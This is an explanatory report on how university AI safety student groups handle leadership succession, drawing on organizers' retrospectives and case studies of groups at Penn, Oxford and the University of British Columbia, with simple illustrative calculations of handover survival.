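# Why AI safety student groups survive or collapse when their organizers leave

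## How campus AI safety groups are run and why they must keep replacing their leaders

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing AI systems or from systems escaping their makers' control. An AI safety group is a student-run university group that teaches and discusses the subject, usually in the hope that some members will go on to work in the field. The organizers who run it are mostly unpaid students. They typically lead for a year or two before they graduate or move on, so a group that lasts a decade has to replace its leaders at least four times.

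Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism student groups. Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2010, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the largest dangers to humanity, and their student groups were teaching the subject before most universities had a separate AI safety group. Much of the written advice on replacing student leaders still comes from effective altruism organizers, who follow the same academic calendar.

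### A year's activities

Most members join through an introductory fellowship, an unpaid reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks. In early 2025, Oxford's group, OAISI, ran its *AI Safety Fellowship HT25* for six weeks at two hours a week, in cohorts of five to eight students, each with a discussion facilitator. Fellows did all the reading during the sessions. The first three weeks covered high-level questions about the risks of advanced AI, and the last three followed either a technical or a governance track.

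Besides the fellowship, groups hold talks and socials to attract newcomers, and run reading groups, technical courses and research projects for keener members to move on to. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, one of the better-established groups, still ran fellowships, reading groups, research projects and general meetings in 2025–26.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, the founders of UBC AI Safety, describes what the group ran in its first year at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. From September to December, it ran four sections of an introductory program, a policy reading group, a casual discussion group and one speaker event. The introductory sections met weekly for two hours over a free dinner, with about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. From January to April, the team cut the introductory program to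 two sections, kept the reading and discussion groups, and added a large social and a technical course in which 15 students met for four hours every Thursday evening.

Applications for the introductory program fell from 58 in the first term to 26 in the second, which other organizers had told the team was normal. Research projects went worst. The team offered an optional project over the mid-term reading break, but nobody completed one, and a one-day sprint in the week before final exams drew two people. Student groups have only a few usable weeks each term, and activities held outside them tend to fail.

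### Who does the work

The British Columbia team grew from four people to twelve within the year. Its autumn program took ten to twelve hours a week, with eight spent facilitating four two-hour introductory sections and two to four preparing for the policy reading group. Booking rooms, ordering dinner and answering email took additional time. This is a modest load for a dozen people to share, but two would struggle to manage it alongside their degrees.

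Facilitators are fairly easy to find. In *Building a campus EA group in no time*, a Princeton graduate student who helped revive the effective altruism group there reports that nine of the twelve members asked to facilitate a summer course agreed, at two hours a week per cohort. The student suggests dividing the rest of the work among core organizers for the fellowship and career advice, someone for publicity, an events chair, a treasurer, and someone to plan social activities.

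Dull, recurring work is harder to share. A former leader of Oxford's AI safety group writes in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that nobody was keen to put up posters, set up rooms, track attendance or write to the university. The leader hesitated to assign these jobs to fellow students who had never agreed to have a boss, and often did them instead. A group with plenty of helpers can therefore still depend on one person.

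Stipends for organizers' time have become scarcer. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of these groups, asked applicants to its organizer fellowship how many hours a week they would commit, and it let group leaders apply on behalf of organizers who worked fewer than ten. It has since stopped paying stipends to undergraduates. The Pathfinder Fellowship, run by the nonprofit Kairos, mentors student organizers and pays for food, events and computing, but it offers stipends only to graduate students.

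### The leadership calendar

Groups recruit in autumn. The Princeton organizer points out that students, especially first-years, are most willing to join clubs in the opening weeks of the academic year. By spring, the leaders know who kept attending, and they choose successors from among them. The Princeton organizer says one sign that a group is doing well is having two or three lead organizers confirmed for the following year.

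The handover follows before the summer. Doane University, in Nebraska, tells its student clubs that many of them change leaders in the spring semester, and UPSU, a British students' union, wants the change complete by the end of the academic year. Some new leaders have paperwork to do almost immediately. At the University of Toronto Mississauga, they must renew their group's recognition over the summer and have the bank account put in their names. New leaders' first large task comes in September, when they have to recruit the members who will later replace them. A weak handover in May can therefore do the most damage a year later, when the group has nobody to choose as its next leaders.

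Dwight Hall's *Tips for Leadership Transitions*, written for student groups at Yale's public service center, recommends changing leaders in January. The old leaders are then still on campus for a term and can mentor the new ones.

In *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Antonio suggests starting the search for a successor a year to a year and a half before the leader steps down completely, with the leader acting only as an adviser by the last term. Antonio bases this rule on interviews with effective altruism organizers and their mentors, and holds it with moderate confidence. It fits a four-year degree reasonably well, since a student can join in the first year, facilitate in the second, lead in the third and spend the fourth bringing on a successor. But Antonio notes that by the time students have learned the ideas well enough to lead, they have little time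 left.

This schedule doesn't work for students with less time at the university. In May 2024, Lucy and Josh attended a workshop that led them to found a group, which they launched in their final undergraduate year. By Antonio's rule, they should have begun looking for successors at about the time they decided to start the group. Students on one-year master's courses, the usual length in Britain, have even less time. They arrive in time for autumn recruitment and leave the next summer, so those chosen in spring can lead only if they stay for a doctorate or a job nearby.

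### Four ways to lose a leader

Groups lose leaders who graduate, become exhausted, lose interest or move early into direct work, meaning a research, policy or operations job in AI safety rather than recruiting others to the field.

Graduation is the easiest departure to plan for, since everyone knows the date. Organizers can also leave for direct work in the middle of a year, and the group's own purpose encourages this. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises organizers not to give up full-time research to do more organizing, because the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own. Some also leave early because they expect AI to match human experts within a few years. Direct work also draws away people who would have made good successors. Antonio lists this among the reasons succession is hard, but adds that it may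 not be a loss overall if the direct work does more good than another year of organizing.

Exhaustion and loss of interest are harder to see from outside, because people can have both and stay in the role. The Oxford leader describes constant low-level stress and says the excitement faded after the first month or so. They carried on out of a sense of obligation and found this very hard to raise with the rest of the team. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a group can be losing its leader for most of a year before anyone starts looking for a replacement.

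Successors drop out in the same ways. In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, Guney Ulas Turker describes a vegan student club whose most likely next president was responsible and hard-working but worried about her coursework and did not want to be visible. Turker kept encouraging her, partly because there was nobody else, but never told her that she was the intended successor. She lost interest and left the club for good, and Turker had to restart the search.

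### Handovers, lapses and other endings

In a handover, a group's organizers pass its leadership, accounts and knowledge to the next organizers. Antonio distinguishes this from succession, which is the search for someone willing to take over. A group can find successors and still hand over badly. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports many effective altruism student groups, called incomplete handover a common problem in its review of 2023/2024.

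Account access is the easiest part of a handover to check. Durham SU's *How To Successfully Handover to Your New Exec Team*, a students' union checklist, has outgoing committees add their successors to the group's email address, remove themselves, pass on contracts and introduce useful contacts. Knowledge takes longer to pass on. Antonio recommends handing over one piece of work at a time, such as the fellowship or the weekly meeting, while the old and new leaders work together.

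An organizer can hand over everything else and still remain the leader in practice. Turker found a willing president for the vegan club but went on calling meetings, drafting plans and stepping in when things went wrong. The members kept treating Turker as the leader, and the new president had little chance to become one. Turker advises letting a candidate try a few of the president's tasks, then share the presidency, then take it over while the old leader only gives advice.

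A lapsed group is one that has stopped running activities, whether or not anyone has formally closed it. Students may later restart it. Most groups pause over the summer, so a summer pause counts as a lapse only if activities have not resumed once the new term has begun.

A closed group is one that somebody has deliberately ended, for instance by taking it off the university's register of clubs. A group can also lapse without anyone closing it, when the last organizer graduates, nobody files a form, and the website stays up. Registers can therefore include lapsed groups, and they can also miss active ones. UBC AI Safety chose not to become an official club, to avoid the red tape, so a count of registered clubs would have missed it in a year when about 50 people took part in its programs.

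A group that merges with another or changes its name has not lapsed, as long as it still works on AI safety. A group that has shrunk to a reading group has not lapsed either, because it still meets. But it may well be close to lapsing, since without an introductory fellowship it has lost its main source of newcomers, and so of future leaders.

### The arithmetic of repeated handovers

A group can be likely to survive each spring's handover and still be unlikely to survive several in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has k possible successors at each handover, and that each is available with probability one half, independently of the others. All of them are unavailable with probability (1/2)^k, so the chance that at least one steps up is 1 − (1/2)^k. If the group survives whenever someone steps up, its chance of surviving four handovers is (1 − (1/2)^k)^4.

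| Possible successors (k) | Chance of surviving one handover | Chance of surviving four handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |

Having five candidates instead of two raises a group's chance of surviving one handover by 22 percentage points and its chance of surviving four handovers by 56 points.

The weak assumption is that candidates decide independently. Organizers are often friends, hear of the same jobs, and may be in the same graduating class. Suppose that five candidates, each with even odds of staying, decide separately in four years out of five, and all stay or all go together in the fifth. The chance that someone steps up is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50%, or 87.5%, the same as with three independent candidates. If the five always decided together, the chance would be 50%, the same as with one candidate.

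A group that has had a good year is likely to have more candidates for the next handover, and a struggling group fewer. British Columbia's launch event drew more than 50 people, and three of them offered to volunteer, which Lucy and Josh attributed to the team's competence. Suppose half of all groups always have two candidates and the other half always have five, each candidate has a 50% chance of taking over, and a group survives if at least one does. After four handovers, about 60% of the groups are left, and nearly three quarters of those have five candidates. Organizers of surviving groups also write most of the retrospectives, so published advice probably comes disproportionately from groups that were never short of candidates.

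One half is a high estimate of the probability if k counts everyone who helps. Turker had about ten motivated volunteers and expected at least one of them to take over the vegan club, but none did. With ten volunteers, the formula gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 1,024. At British Columbia, only one of the 32 students admitted to the first introductory program wanted to facilitate the next term, and facilitating is a much smaller commitment than leading the group.

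## University of Pennsylvania: a group that lapsed in late 2024 and was restarted in 2026

In August 2026, two students at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) asked for help restarting an AI safety group that had lapsed before they arrived. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) describes the old group as "quite active until late 2024". The restart's two organizers, Hazem and Rhone, were about to begin their second year. Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why the first group stopped, so the possible causes have to be inferred from the web pages it left behind.

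### The first group

The group called itself SafeAI@Penn. Its page on the university's club register, Penn Clubs' *Safe AI @ Penn*, puts its membership at 20 to 50 and describes a weekly meeting, open to anyone, where members discussed technical research papers.

SafeAI@Penn's website, *The hub for AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania*, lists ten updates from February 2023 to December 2024. Five announce that an academic conference had accepted a member's paper, and another announces that a technique from one member's paper had been added to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Two are about talks, one in April 2024 by Jan Kirchner, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and one that November by Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs.

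Some members were doctoral students. SafeAI@Penn's July 2024 newsletter, *Concept Engineering Detox*, describes a method two of them had developed to make a language model produce less harmful text. They broke the model's internal activity down into concepts, removed the undesirable ones and rebuilt the rest. In the newsletter, the group also thanked several of Penn's research centers for their support. Half a year before it went quiet, the group had members with published research, outside speakers and supporters among the faculty.

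The site's last update, from 30 December 2024, announces that Alexander Chen, a second-year student and an organizer, had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tang had given his talk five weeks earlier.

Even the date of the lapse is uncertain. Hazem and Rhone arrived at Penn afterward and may have inferred "late 2024" from the site's last entries. The weekly meetings could have stopped earlier, or continued into 2025 without anyone updating the site.

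### Possible causes

Chen's new job is the only sign of a departure on the group's site, and it fits the pattern of organizers leaving in the middle of a year. But it's unclear from the site whether Chen left Penn or stopped organizing, or how many other organizers there were. If Chen also maintained the site, the updates would have ended then even if the group had kept meeting. If the group did stop because one second-year student took a job, nobody else was ready to lead it, and another departure would probably have ended it before long.

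Graduation doesn't easily explain a lapse in late 2024, because most Penn students graduate in May and Chen would normally have graduated in 2027. But it could have had a delayed effect. If experienced organizers left in May 2024 and nobody replaced them, the group would have started the autumn short of leaders, and its public successes could have hidden this. Conferences accept papers months after researchers do the work, so the paper accepted in September 2024 is evidence of research done that spring or earlier, and is little evidence of who was running meetings in the autumn.

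The stipend explanation rests mostly on timing. In December 2024, the month of the site's last update, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop paying undergraduate organizers. But it expected existing grants to run to the end of that academic year, so anyone at Penn with a grant should still have had money in the spring. It isn't clear that SafeAI@Penn's organizers had grants. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists Penn among the places where the funder supported organizers between 2022 and 2024, but the program also covered effective altruism groups, and the list doesn't show which kind Penn's organizers were running. The announcement may have discouraged someone from taking over for 2025–26, which would help explain why nobody revived the group that autumn, but not why it went quiet in December 2024.

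The group may also have been bad at producing new leaders. Its public updates were nearly all about research and talks, and neither its site nor its Penn Clubs page mentions an introductory fellowship. A weekly discussion of technical papers suits doctoral students, but a first-year who has never read such a paper may not come back, so a group can look strong while training few successors. This is a guess based on what two short pages leave out, and the group may have run an introductory course without advertising it there.

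### What the restart required

In early August 2026, Hazem and Rhone were still regaining access to the old group's email account, Slack workspace, Penn Clubs page and data. Outgoing organizers can usually hand over most of this in an afternoon, but about twenty months after a lapse, new organizers have to find out who controls each account and reach people who may have left the university. Hazem and galchen2 don't say who was helping them or how long it had taken.

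The accounts are worth recovering because they may help organizers reach former members. A first-year who joined in autumn 2024 would only be starting their third year when the restart began, and could be persuaded to come back. After that class graduates in 2028, hardly any undergraduates will remember the first group, and restarting it would be much like founding a new one.

The organizers also needed money and advice. They had found two mentors and were starting the Pathfinder Fellowship. They credit the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for students willing to found groups, with pushing them to begin.

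In their notice, Hazem and Rhone ask for more organizers, someone to run a fellowship (ideally one on policy) and help with a student newsletter. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative identifies two main burdens of founding a group. The founder has to speak in public and become known on campus as "the AI safety person", usually alone, and organizing takes a lot of time from students who are often busy with other ambitious projects. Restarting a group that few current students remember is about as hard in both ways, though Hazem and Rhone can share the work.

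Because of the lapse, the group also missed at least one autumn of recruiting. If SafeAI@Penn had run a fellowship in 2025, some of the participants could have facilitated in 2026. Without them, Hazem and Rhone had to find facilitators elsewhere or teach the first course themselves, with only a few weeks left before term.

Both leaders should graduate in 2029, so by Antonio's rule they could wait until late 2027 to start looking for successors. If they have found nobody by the time they graduate, the group will probably lose all its leaders at once.

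### Why a favourable campus did not save the first group

Hazem and galchen2 argue that Penn is an especially good place for an AI safety group. It has an AI center, an AI major and a yearly AI Month. Its faculty center for safe and trustworthy AI, ASSET, ran an AI safety reading group in summer 2026, though few undergraduates took part. The effective altruism group is active, so the safety group can recruit from it. Hazem also thinks many students find it plausible that AI will match human abilities, but Rhone disagrees.

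Most of this was already true when the first group stopped. Penn's engineering school launched the ASSET Center in summer 2022. In its July 2024 newsletter, SafeAI@Penn thanked ASSET and other centers, and mentioned the new AI major and the $750 million that Penn was putting into AI and machine learning. AI Month is due to take place for the fourth time in April 2027, so if it has run every year, it began in April 2024. The effective altruism group may be the exception, since it's unclear whether it was active in late 2024.

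Another student AI club at Penn survived its founder's graduation. Keshav Ramji started MLR@Penn, a machine-learning research club, in 2023, and Penn Engineering reports that it quickly grew to dozens of students and continued after he graduated in 2024. The university is likely to flatter its own clubs, but its article suggests that Penn students could keep an AI club going through a change of leader, so the cause of SafeAI@Penn's lapse probably lay in the group itself. Its focus on AI safety may have contributed, since a general machine-learning research club can draw on many more students.

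A strong AI campus supplies members and speakers, but someone still has to organize the weekly meetings. Faculty can host their own reading group without taking on the administration of a student club. Interest in AI can also draw leaders away, because companies compete for students who know the field. xAI hired Chen when Chen was a second-year undergraduate. The conditions that made it easy to fill a meeting at Penn may also have made it harder to keep an organizer.

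The clearest change by 2026 was that two students were willing to lead, and people outside Penn were urging them to do it.

### The search for founders at nearby colleges

Such students can be hard to find. Jason Chin, who co-leads the Seeding Initiative, wondered in a reply to the restart notice whether Philadelphia could become a hub for AI safety and effective altruism. Hazem answered that they had personally tried and failed to find people to start effective altruism groups at nearby Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore.

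Hazem doesn't say how they searched or why nobody agreed. Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore are small, with fewer than 2,000 undergraduates each, but Drexel is a large university. Open Philanthropy supported organizers at all three small colleges at some point between 2022 and 2024. If those organizers were running effective altruism groups, the groups had probably lapsed by the time Hazem searched, and had left nobody who wanted to restart them.

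### Other lapsed groups

AISafety.com, a website that helps people enter the field, lists other inactive groups in its directory *In-person AI safety communities*, last updated on 30 March 2026. They include the groups at Waterloo in Canada and Würzburg in Germany, and Munich AI Alignment, which the directory describes as a hub for research, coworking and reading rather than a student group. It rates the groups at the University of Southern California (USC) and at Maastricht in the Netherlands "semi-active". The directory doesn't explain any of these ratings.

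| Group | Rating, March 2026 | Open Philanthropy support for organizers there, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | Inactive | Yes |
| Würzburg | Inactive | Not listed |
| Munich | Inactive | Yes, at an effective altruism group |
| USC | Semi-active | Yes |
| Maastricht | Semi-active | Yes |
| Penn | Semi-active | Yes |

Waterloo, USC, Maastricht and Penn all had funded organizers before the AI safety groups there faded. That doesn't show that the funding did no good, because those organizers may have run a different group at the same university, and Open Philanthropy also funded organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Durham, where the directory rates the AI safety groups "very active".

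The directory's ratings overstate the activity of groups that have stopped. SafeAI@Penn was still rated "semi-active" in March 2026, more than a year after its last update, but the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's 2026 appeal for founders lists both Penn and USC among its priority universities without a group. A "semi-active" rating may mean only that someone once ran a group there and nobody has reported that it stopped.

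Other groups may have lapsed too. Of the 36 universities and colleges that the Seeding Initiative names, nine are also on Open Philanthropy's list of places with funded organizers: Penn, USC, Duke, Vanderbilt, William & Mary, Harvey Mudd, Claremont McKenna, Swarthmore and Williams. Some of the nine may never have had an AI safety group, because their organizers were running effective altruism groups that may still exist. Others may have had one that disappeared without public notice.

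Effective altruism groups, such as the one at Princeton, have also lapsed and been revived. Chin mentions playing a small part in reviving the University of Virginia's group while founding an AI safety group there, but doesn't say why the earlier effective altruism group stopped.

### Why so few lapsed groups leave an account

When a group lapses, the people who could write about it have often left. Its last organizer may have a new job and may not consider the group finished until a term has passed without a meeting. By then, writing about it means publicly explaining a failure to other organizers and funders, when the group no longer exists to use the lesson. Organizers who hand over successfully have more reason to write, because their successors can use the advice.

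Restarted groups are an exception because new organizers have to mention the old group when they ask for help. Penn's lapse is easy to find only because Hazem and galchen2 wrote half a sentence about it. If they had started a group under a new name and never mentioned SafeAI@Penn, there would be little to find except an old website and a misleading rating in a directory.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 groups lapse and students later restart 10 of them. If half of the 60 surviving groups, half of the restarted groups and one of the 30 that never restart publish an account, readers would find 36 accounts. Only six would be about a lapse, although 40% of the groups had lapsed, and five of those six would come from restarted groups.

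The real proportions are unknown, but the known restarts follow this pattern. Penn, Princeton and Virginia are all selective universities where students still knew people who could help them restart their groups. If the only organizer at a small college graduated and nobody looked for a replacement, there might be no record that the group had lapsed.

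## Oxford and British Columbia: two handovers described by the leaders who left

Organizers sometimes describe how they found a successor, but they seldom write about groups that lapsed. A former leader of Oxford's AI safety group and the two founders of UBC AI Safety, in Vancouver, have each published an account of running their group and then leaving it. The Oxford leader took over when few people were willing to organize, a shortage that the group's earlier recruiting had helped to create. The Vancouver founders knew before they began that they would graduate within a year.

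### Oxford: a group of people who preferred research

Students founded Oxford's group in January 2022, within the university's existing AI society. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the founders write that their working aim was to increase the number and quality of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research. They later added a note that their objectives had changed and that they no longer endorsed everything in the post.

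The later leader, who ran the group for a year, describes activities that still suited the original aim. The group held weekly talks followed by socials with free food. It also ran reading groups and research "labs", where members spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on a small project with light mentoring. The organizers hoped that the talks and food would attract people, and that those who were interested would join a reading group or a lab, which would help them enter the field faster.

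This plan also determined who would be around when the group needed a new leader. A student who liked the talks but not reading papers had little reason to join a reading group, and one bored by the reading group was unlikely to give five hours a week to a lab. The members who stayed longest would mostly have been those who liked research, and the labs gave them more practice at it. Members could take part without planning a term or recruiting volunteers, so someone could attend for a year without anyone noticing their talent for that work.

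Status made the shortage worse. According to the leader, members thought research was cooler and more prestigious than community building. Anyone who volunteered to lead would have less time for the work they and their friends admired.

When the leadership position opened, the candidates were very smart but, in the eventual leader's view, mostly disorganized. The leader, already busy and stressed, didn't feel well suited to the job either but was still one of the best candidates. They took it because it felt as if nobody else would. Looking back, they call this totally predictable.

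### What a reluctant leader does with the job

The leader mostly kept the previous year's plan because that was easier than designing a new one, and because they assumed smarter people had already worked out how to run such a group. They now think making their own plan would have given them more energy, even if the plan had turned out much the same.

The inherited plan also required logistics, talks and general introductory socials, which they found stressful and liked least. They enjoyed reading groups, co-working and research sprints. The members they led had the same tastes, as one would expect if the group had selected leaders and members in the same way.

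The talks took a lot of effort for what they achieved. Most of the keenest members were happy to come to socials without a talk beforehand, and the leader thinks two or three talks would have been enough to bring in newcomers. The leader was slow to cut the series, partly because the team had already put so much work into it and partly because they had never decided what evidence would make them stop. The leader underestimated how long everything would take, even after tracking their hours, and now suggests multiplying a reasonable estimate by two or three.

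Members gladly took charge of projects that excited them, and the leader credits the group's biggest successes to people who were responsible for one thing they loved. But the dull work fell to the leader. If volunteers choose their work and the leader does the rest, the leader's job becomes a collection of tasks that nobody else wanted. Other members can see this, which makes the job harder to pass on.

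The shortage could have recurred every year, because a tired leader has little time to look for a different kind of member, and the next leader then has to come from the same pool. At Oxford this didn't happen, at least at the next handover. The leader says that it went very well but was very lucky, and wishes the group had begun planning a year before they took over. They don't say who the successor was or why the handover was lucky. But with so few suitable people, having one more or one fewer capable student can decide whether a group continues.

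All of this is one person's view. The leader wrote it with some help from an AI model, for a week when the EA Forum encourages people to post unfinished drafts. The leader did not show it to the rest of the team and says they might disagree completely.

### The Oxford leader's advice

The leader's main advice on succession is to build a community that includes people who enjoy organizing, starting on the first day. A group can do this without giving up on researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 20 committed members, each with a 5% chance of being both willing and able to lead, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the group also recruits two people who enjoy organizing, each with a 50% chance of taking over, the chance rises to 1 − (0.95^20 × 0.5^2), or 91%.

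They also suggest cutting the group down to the activities that people are excited to lead, and setting a low bar for success. A smaller job is easier to do and to hand on. But if Oxford had kept only what its leader enjoyed, it would have dropped the general socials and most of the talks, which brought in the newcomers. The leader wants to keep a few talks to bring in newcomers, since students in a packed first term often miss the events of the first two weeks.

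The leader also suggests replacing the usual hierarchy with semi-autonomous cells, each run by someone who cares about its work. The group had moved close to this by the end of the year, and the leader thinks it should have gone further and been more open about it. They found the middle ground worst, where people had vague responsibilities and occasional check-ins, and jobs got dropped. Cells don't ensure that the dull work gets done, so the leader also recommends a shared list of recurring tasks and an agreement at the start that everyone will do some of them.

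The last piece of advice is to ask for help even when it feels embarrassing. The leader wishes, for instance, that they had approached Oxford's effective altruism group and trusted people to say no if they wanted to. Someone who assumes nobody else will take a job may never ask, and so may never find out whether anyone would.

### Oxford after the handover

It isn't clear what became of the first group. It may have relaunched as the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), or it may have stopped before OAISI started. OAISI's *Current members*, a committee list from around spring 2025, names Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as co-founders. Marsh was then a third-year student, so he is unlikely to have been at Oxford when the first group began in January 2022.

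OAISI's committee was better placed for a handover than the one the former leader describes. Its president was a second-year undergraduate, and the other four members ranged from a first-year undergraduate to a doctoral student, so they wouldn't all graduate together. One member helped run the introductory programs, and another helped run the projects group. Marsh had taken leave from his degree to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, but stayed on as an adviser.

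An undated page on OAISI's website lists three current activities: a weekly dinner for technical AI safety researchers, a reading group that is already full, and a project evening every Thursday in term. Much of this program would appeal mainly to people who like research, as the older group's program did.

### British Columbia: founders with one year

Lucy and Josh set goals for UBC AI Safety before their final year began. The first was to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. These students would form a core group and plan what came next. A group whose founders are about to graduate needs such people, though Lucy and Josh don't describe this goal as succession planning. They also wanted weekly conversations about AI safety, a visible presence on campus and, within two years, at least four people working in the field because of the group.

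They knew few other students who shared their interest. They asked at events, in the university's effective altruism club and in online chat groups, but most people couldn't suggest anyone. They still had a team of four before the group launched, which they attribute to luck and networking. The program now called the Pathfinder Fellowship also helped them plan the year and apply for funding.

The launch event took place early in the autumn term, while funding was uncertain. The team opened with an exercise in which people stood along a line according to how strongly they agreed with statements about AI. A short presentation, homemade sandwiches and small-group discussion followed. Two of the three guests who volunteered that evening had joined the core team by the end of the year.

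Only three of the more than 50 guests volunteered, so the size of the crowd mattered. It helped that UBC has over 60,000 students and that interest in language models was growing. The volunteers had watched four students run an event and wanted to help run the next one, whereas Oxford's members had mostly joined to learn about research.

By the end of the year the leadership team had twelve people. Two of the eight new members had been launch volunteers, and Lucy and Josh don't say where the other six came from. The introductory program can't have supplied many of them directly, since only one of its first 32 participants wanted to facilitate. As the team grew, the founders stopped inviting everyone to the weekly leadership meeting and asked only those who needed to be there, which reduced the amount of talk in meetings and saved volunteers some time.

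### A founder leaves for London

Lucy spent the second term in London on the Pivotal Fellowship, working full-time on AI safety. The rest of the team took on more of the work and reorganized so that each program had a lead. Lucy and Josh report that this worked because most of the leads were organized and needed little oversight.

The group started its technical course that term, while she was away. Justice, a doctoral student in computer science, led the course. He had already been through a research training program in AI safety and had time to work through the material beforehand.

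He was available partly by accident. Justice says that the ideal alternative would have been paid AI safety research, but his grant application had failed. If it had succeeded, the group might have lost the course, although its other programs had their own leads and could have continued.

Lucy's absence was a partial rehearsal for the handover. The program leads had a term to learn their jobs while Josh was still there, and the founders could see who managed without supervision. Turker's vegan club never had such a period because Turker kept stepping in. But a rehearsal with one founder still in charge leaves out some of the leader's work, such as deciding what to do when a program lead resigns.

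Lucy and Josh encourage organizers to make time for their own careers, especially if they expect advanced AI soon. When Lucy and Josh did this, it also prepared the group for losing both of them.

### Why choosing successors was still hard

The founders knew when they were leaving, had a team of twelve and had already tried working without one founder. They still found it hard to identify successors. They don't explain why in detail, but their figures on participants suggest that most members were interested in AI safety but not very committed to it.

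More than 150 people joined the group's Slack workspace, about three times as many as took part in its programs. In the first term, the team asked participants in the introductory program to rate, from one to five, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered at the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered at the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

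Even this small rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The answers were anonymous, and six fewer people answered at the end. If the 16 who answered at the end had given the same ratings at the start, the other six would only need to have averaged 2.67 at the start to account for the whole increase. This is quite possible, since less interested people are the most likely to stop coming.

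However, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group influenced at least some of those decisions. If the group made the difference for most of the seven, it exceeded their goal of four, but they can't establish that. Some may have joined the group because they were already heading into the field.

Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to redirect many students, because he thought they gave their careers so little thought. He now suspects that AI safety jobs seem out of reach to them. There are few openings, the group has no famous alumni, and few people on the faculty or in the city work in the field. Some students also face financial or family pressure. These obstacles would discourage organizing too, because a student who sees no future in AI safety has less reason to spend ten hours a week running a group.

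The group's broad scope caused another difficulty. The founders welcomed people worried about bias and deepfakes as well as those worried about extinction, but emphasized extinction. Most members cared more about present-day harms and wanted the group to discuss them, which the founders describe as a tug-of-war. They later narrowed the programs to extreme risks, and they advise new groups to establish that focus before expanding. When founders leave, the most engaged member may want to lead a different group from the one they built.

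### What the founders passed on

The founders advise starting with one-to-one conversations with the most engaged members to find out whether they are interested in the work and suited to it. These conversations can prevent Turker's mistake of never telling a candidate that she was the intended successor. They also identify people who would say yes but assume that somebody else has already been chosen.

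Next, every team member should thoroughly document their own role before the academic year ends. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* also recommends a succession plan with clear documentation. This is easier when each program has a lead, because twelve people can each describe one job instead of a single leader having to describe the whole group during final exams.

The group struggled all year to find rooms because it wasn't an official club and couldn't book them easily. Lucy and Josh suggest befriending graduate students or professors, or finding students with booking privileges. A successor can learn from a document whom to ask, but may still need an introduction.

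The founders regret not holding a leadership social at the end of the year to celebrate the handover. A public event helps members learn who is now in charge and makes it easier for the old leaders to stop leading.

When they wrote their account, the Vancouver founders were moving into direct work and handing the group to people they call capable successors. The successors planned to add a project to every program, list the skills that research programs look for, and hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in AI safety. Unlike the Oxford leader, who regretted running somebody else's plan, they seem to have started with changes they chose themselves.

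The group was probably still running in 2025–26. *In-person AI safety communities* rated it "active" in March 2026, nearly a year after the founders' last term. This is weak evidence, because the directory's ratings are slow to change when groups stop, as Penn's was. The rating also predates the 2026–27 academic year, and it is unclear whether the group resumed that September. Any successor who was in their third year when the founders left would have graduated by then, requiring a second handover.

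### What organizers at thirteen groups thought

In October 2024, Agustín Covarrubias and Ovic published *AI Safety University Organizing*, which summarizes the opinions of organizers from 13 AI safety groups. One of its conclusions is that succession planning is a significant challenge. They mark this conclusion "confident", the middle of three levels.

Covarrubias and Ovic gathered the opinions in stages, starting with an online meeting of 13 organizers and prospective organizers from nine universities in June 2024. They then asked organizers at 11 universities to write about two pages each on how their group worked, in separate documents so that they wouldn't repeat each other's views. Seven replied. In August, about 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people running AI safety groups, voted on 21 claims drawn mainly from those documents and discussed eight of them.

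The finding about succession is a shared impression, since nobody counted how many handovers had failed. The guide states it in one line, without reasons or remedies. The suggested questions for the written accounts covered recruitment, activities and outside support but not succession, so some organizers may have raised it unprompted. Or it may have come up only in discussion, where a group can quickly adopt one person's complaint.

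The sample was small and self-selected. There were about 70 AI safety groups at the time, and the guide describes the participants as coming from some of the world's top ones. The workshop was for active organizers, so it probably missed groups that had already lapsed, including those with the worst succession problems. The discussions may therefore have understated how hard succession is. Many of the groups were also only a few years old and had been through few handovers. Covarrubias and Ovic call the conclusions rough early guesses.

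Some of the votes are relevant to how Oxford recruited. Nine organizers disagreed that groups should choose participants for talent over motivation, and three agreed. Seven thought research projects were a good next step after an introductory course, and five did not. Neither question was about finding leaders, but a group that selects for technical talent and then offers research projects is likely to end up with members like Oxford's.

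The organizers also agreed with the Oxford leader that running a few programs well is better than running many with too little support. Most found graduate students hard to attract, and some suggested offering them a leadership or mentoring role, as UBC did with Justice. Most undergraduate leaders have less time left at their university than a doctoral student will spend there, so recruiting a doctoral student could also keep a group going through a change of president.

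### An inherited shortage and a known deadline

The Oxford leader's predecessors had recruited members for research, and by the time the shortage of organizers became obvious, it was too late to find a different kind of member that year. UBC's founders inherited no members, and from the first event they attracted people who wanted to help run the group. Georgia Tech's organizers likewise advise groups to pick out promising people during the fellowship and invest heavily in them.

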